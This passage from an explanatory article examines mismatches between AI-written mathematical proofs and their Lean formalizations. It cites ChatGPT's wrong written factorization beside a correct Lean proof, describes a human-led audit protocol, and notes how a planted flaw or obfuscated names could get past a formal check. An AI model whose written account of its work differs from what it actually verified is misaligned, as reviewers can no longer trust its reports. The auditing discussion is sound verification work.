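which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the formal proof is sound, but the written proof is still wrong.

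Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is not one of the 722 manuscripts. At one point, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

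This matters less to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because they can rely on the formal proof if the formal statement is right. A reader who wants to reuse a lemma from the manuscript also needs the written argument to be right.

No program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Bastounis and colleagues prove that this task is in general harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve. Eigner and colleagues therefore propose an audit that leaves ambiguous readings to a person. The auditor finalizes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can replace a hard claim with an easier one. Each formal statement is then translated literally back into ordinary language and compared with the original. The auditor also changes one hypothesis or constant at a time and reruns the check. If the proof still passes without a hypothesis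 that the manuscript treats as essential, the formal version probably states a different claim.

Even a faithful statement can fail to capture the intended question if the original was badly worded. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* describes models that refuted conjectures "exactly as stated" and then listed amendments that would make the counterexamples fail. One counterexample was a graph with a single vertex, which the people who posed the conjecture may never have meant to include.

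Formal checking in Lean would reject a false step, but someone planting a flaw could instead add an extra hypothesis or subtly alter a definition. To find such a flaw, a judge would have to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the manuscript. That usually takes much less reading than the proof, though the comparison can be made harder. Xie notes that one of the release's Lean developments has obfuscated names, so a reader can't rely on them to tell what each definition means.
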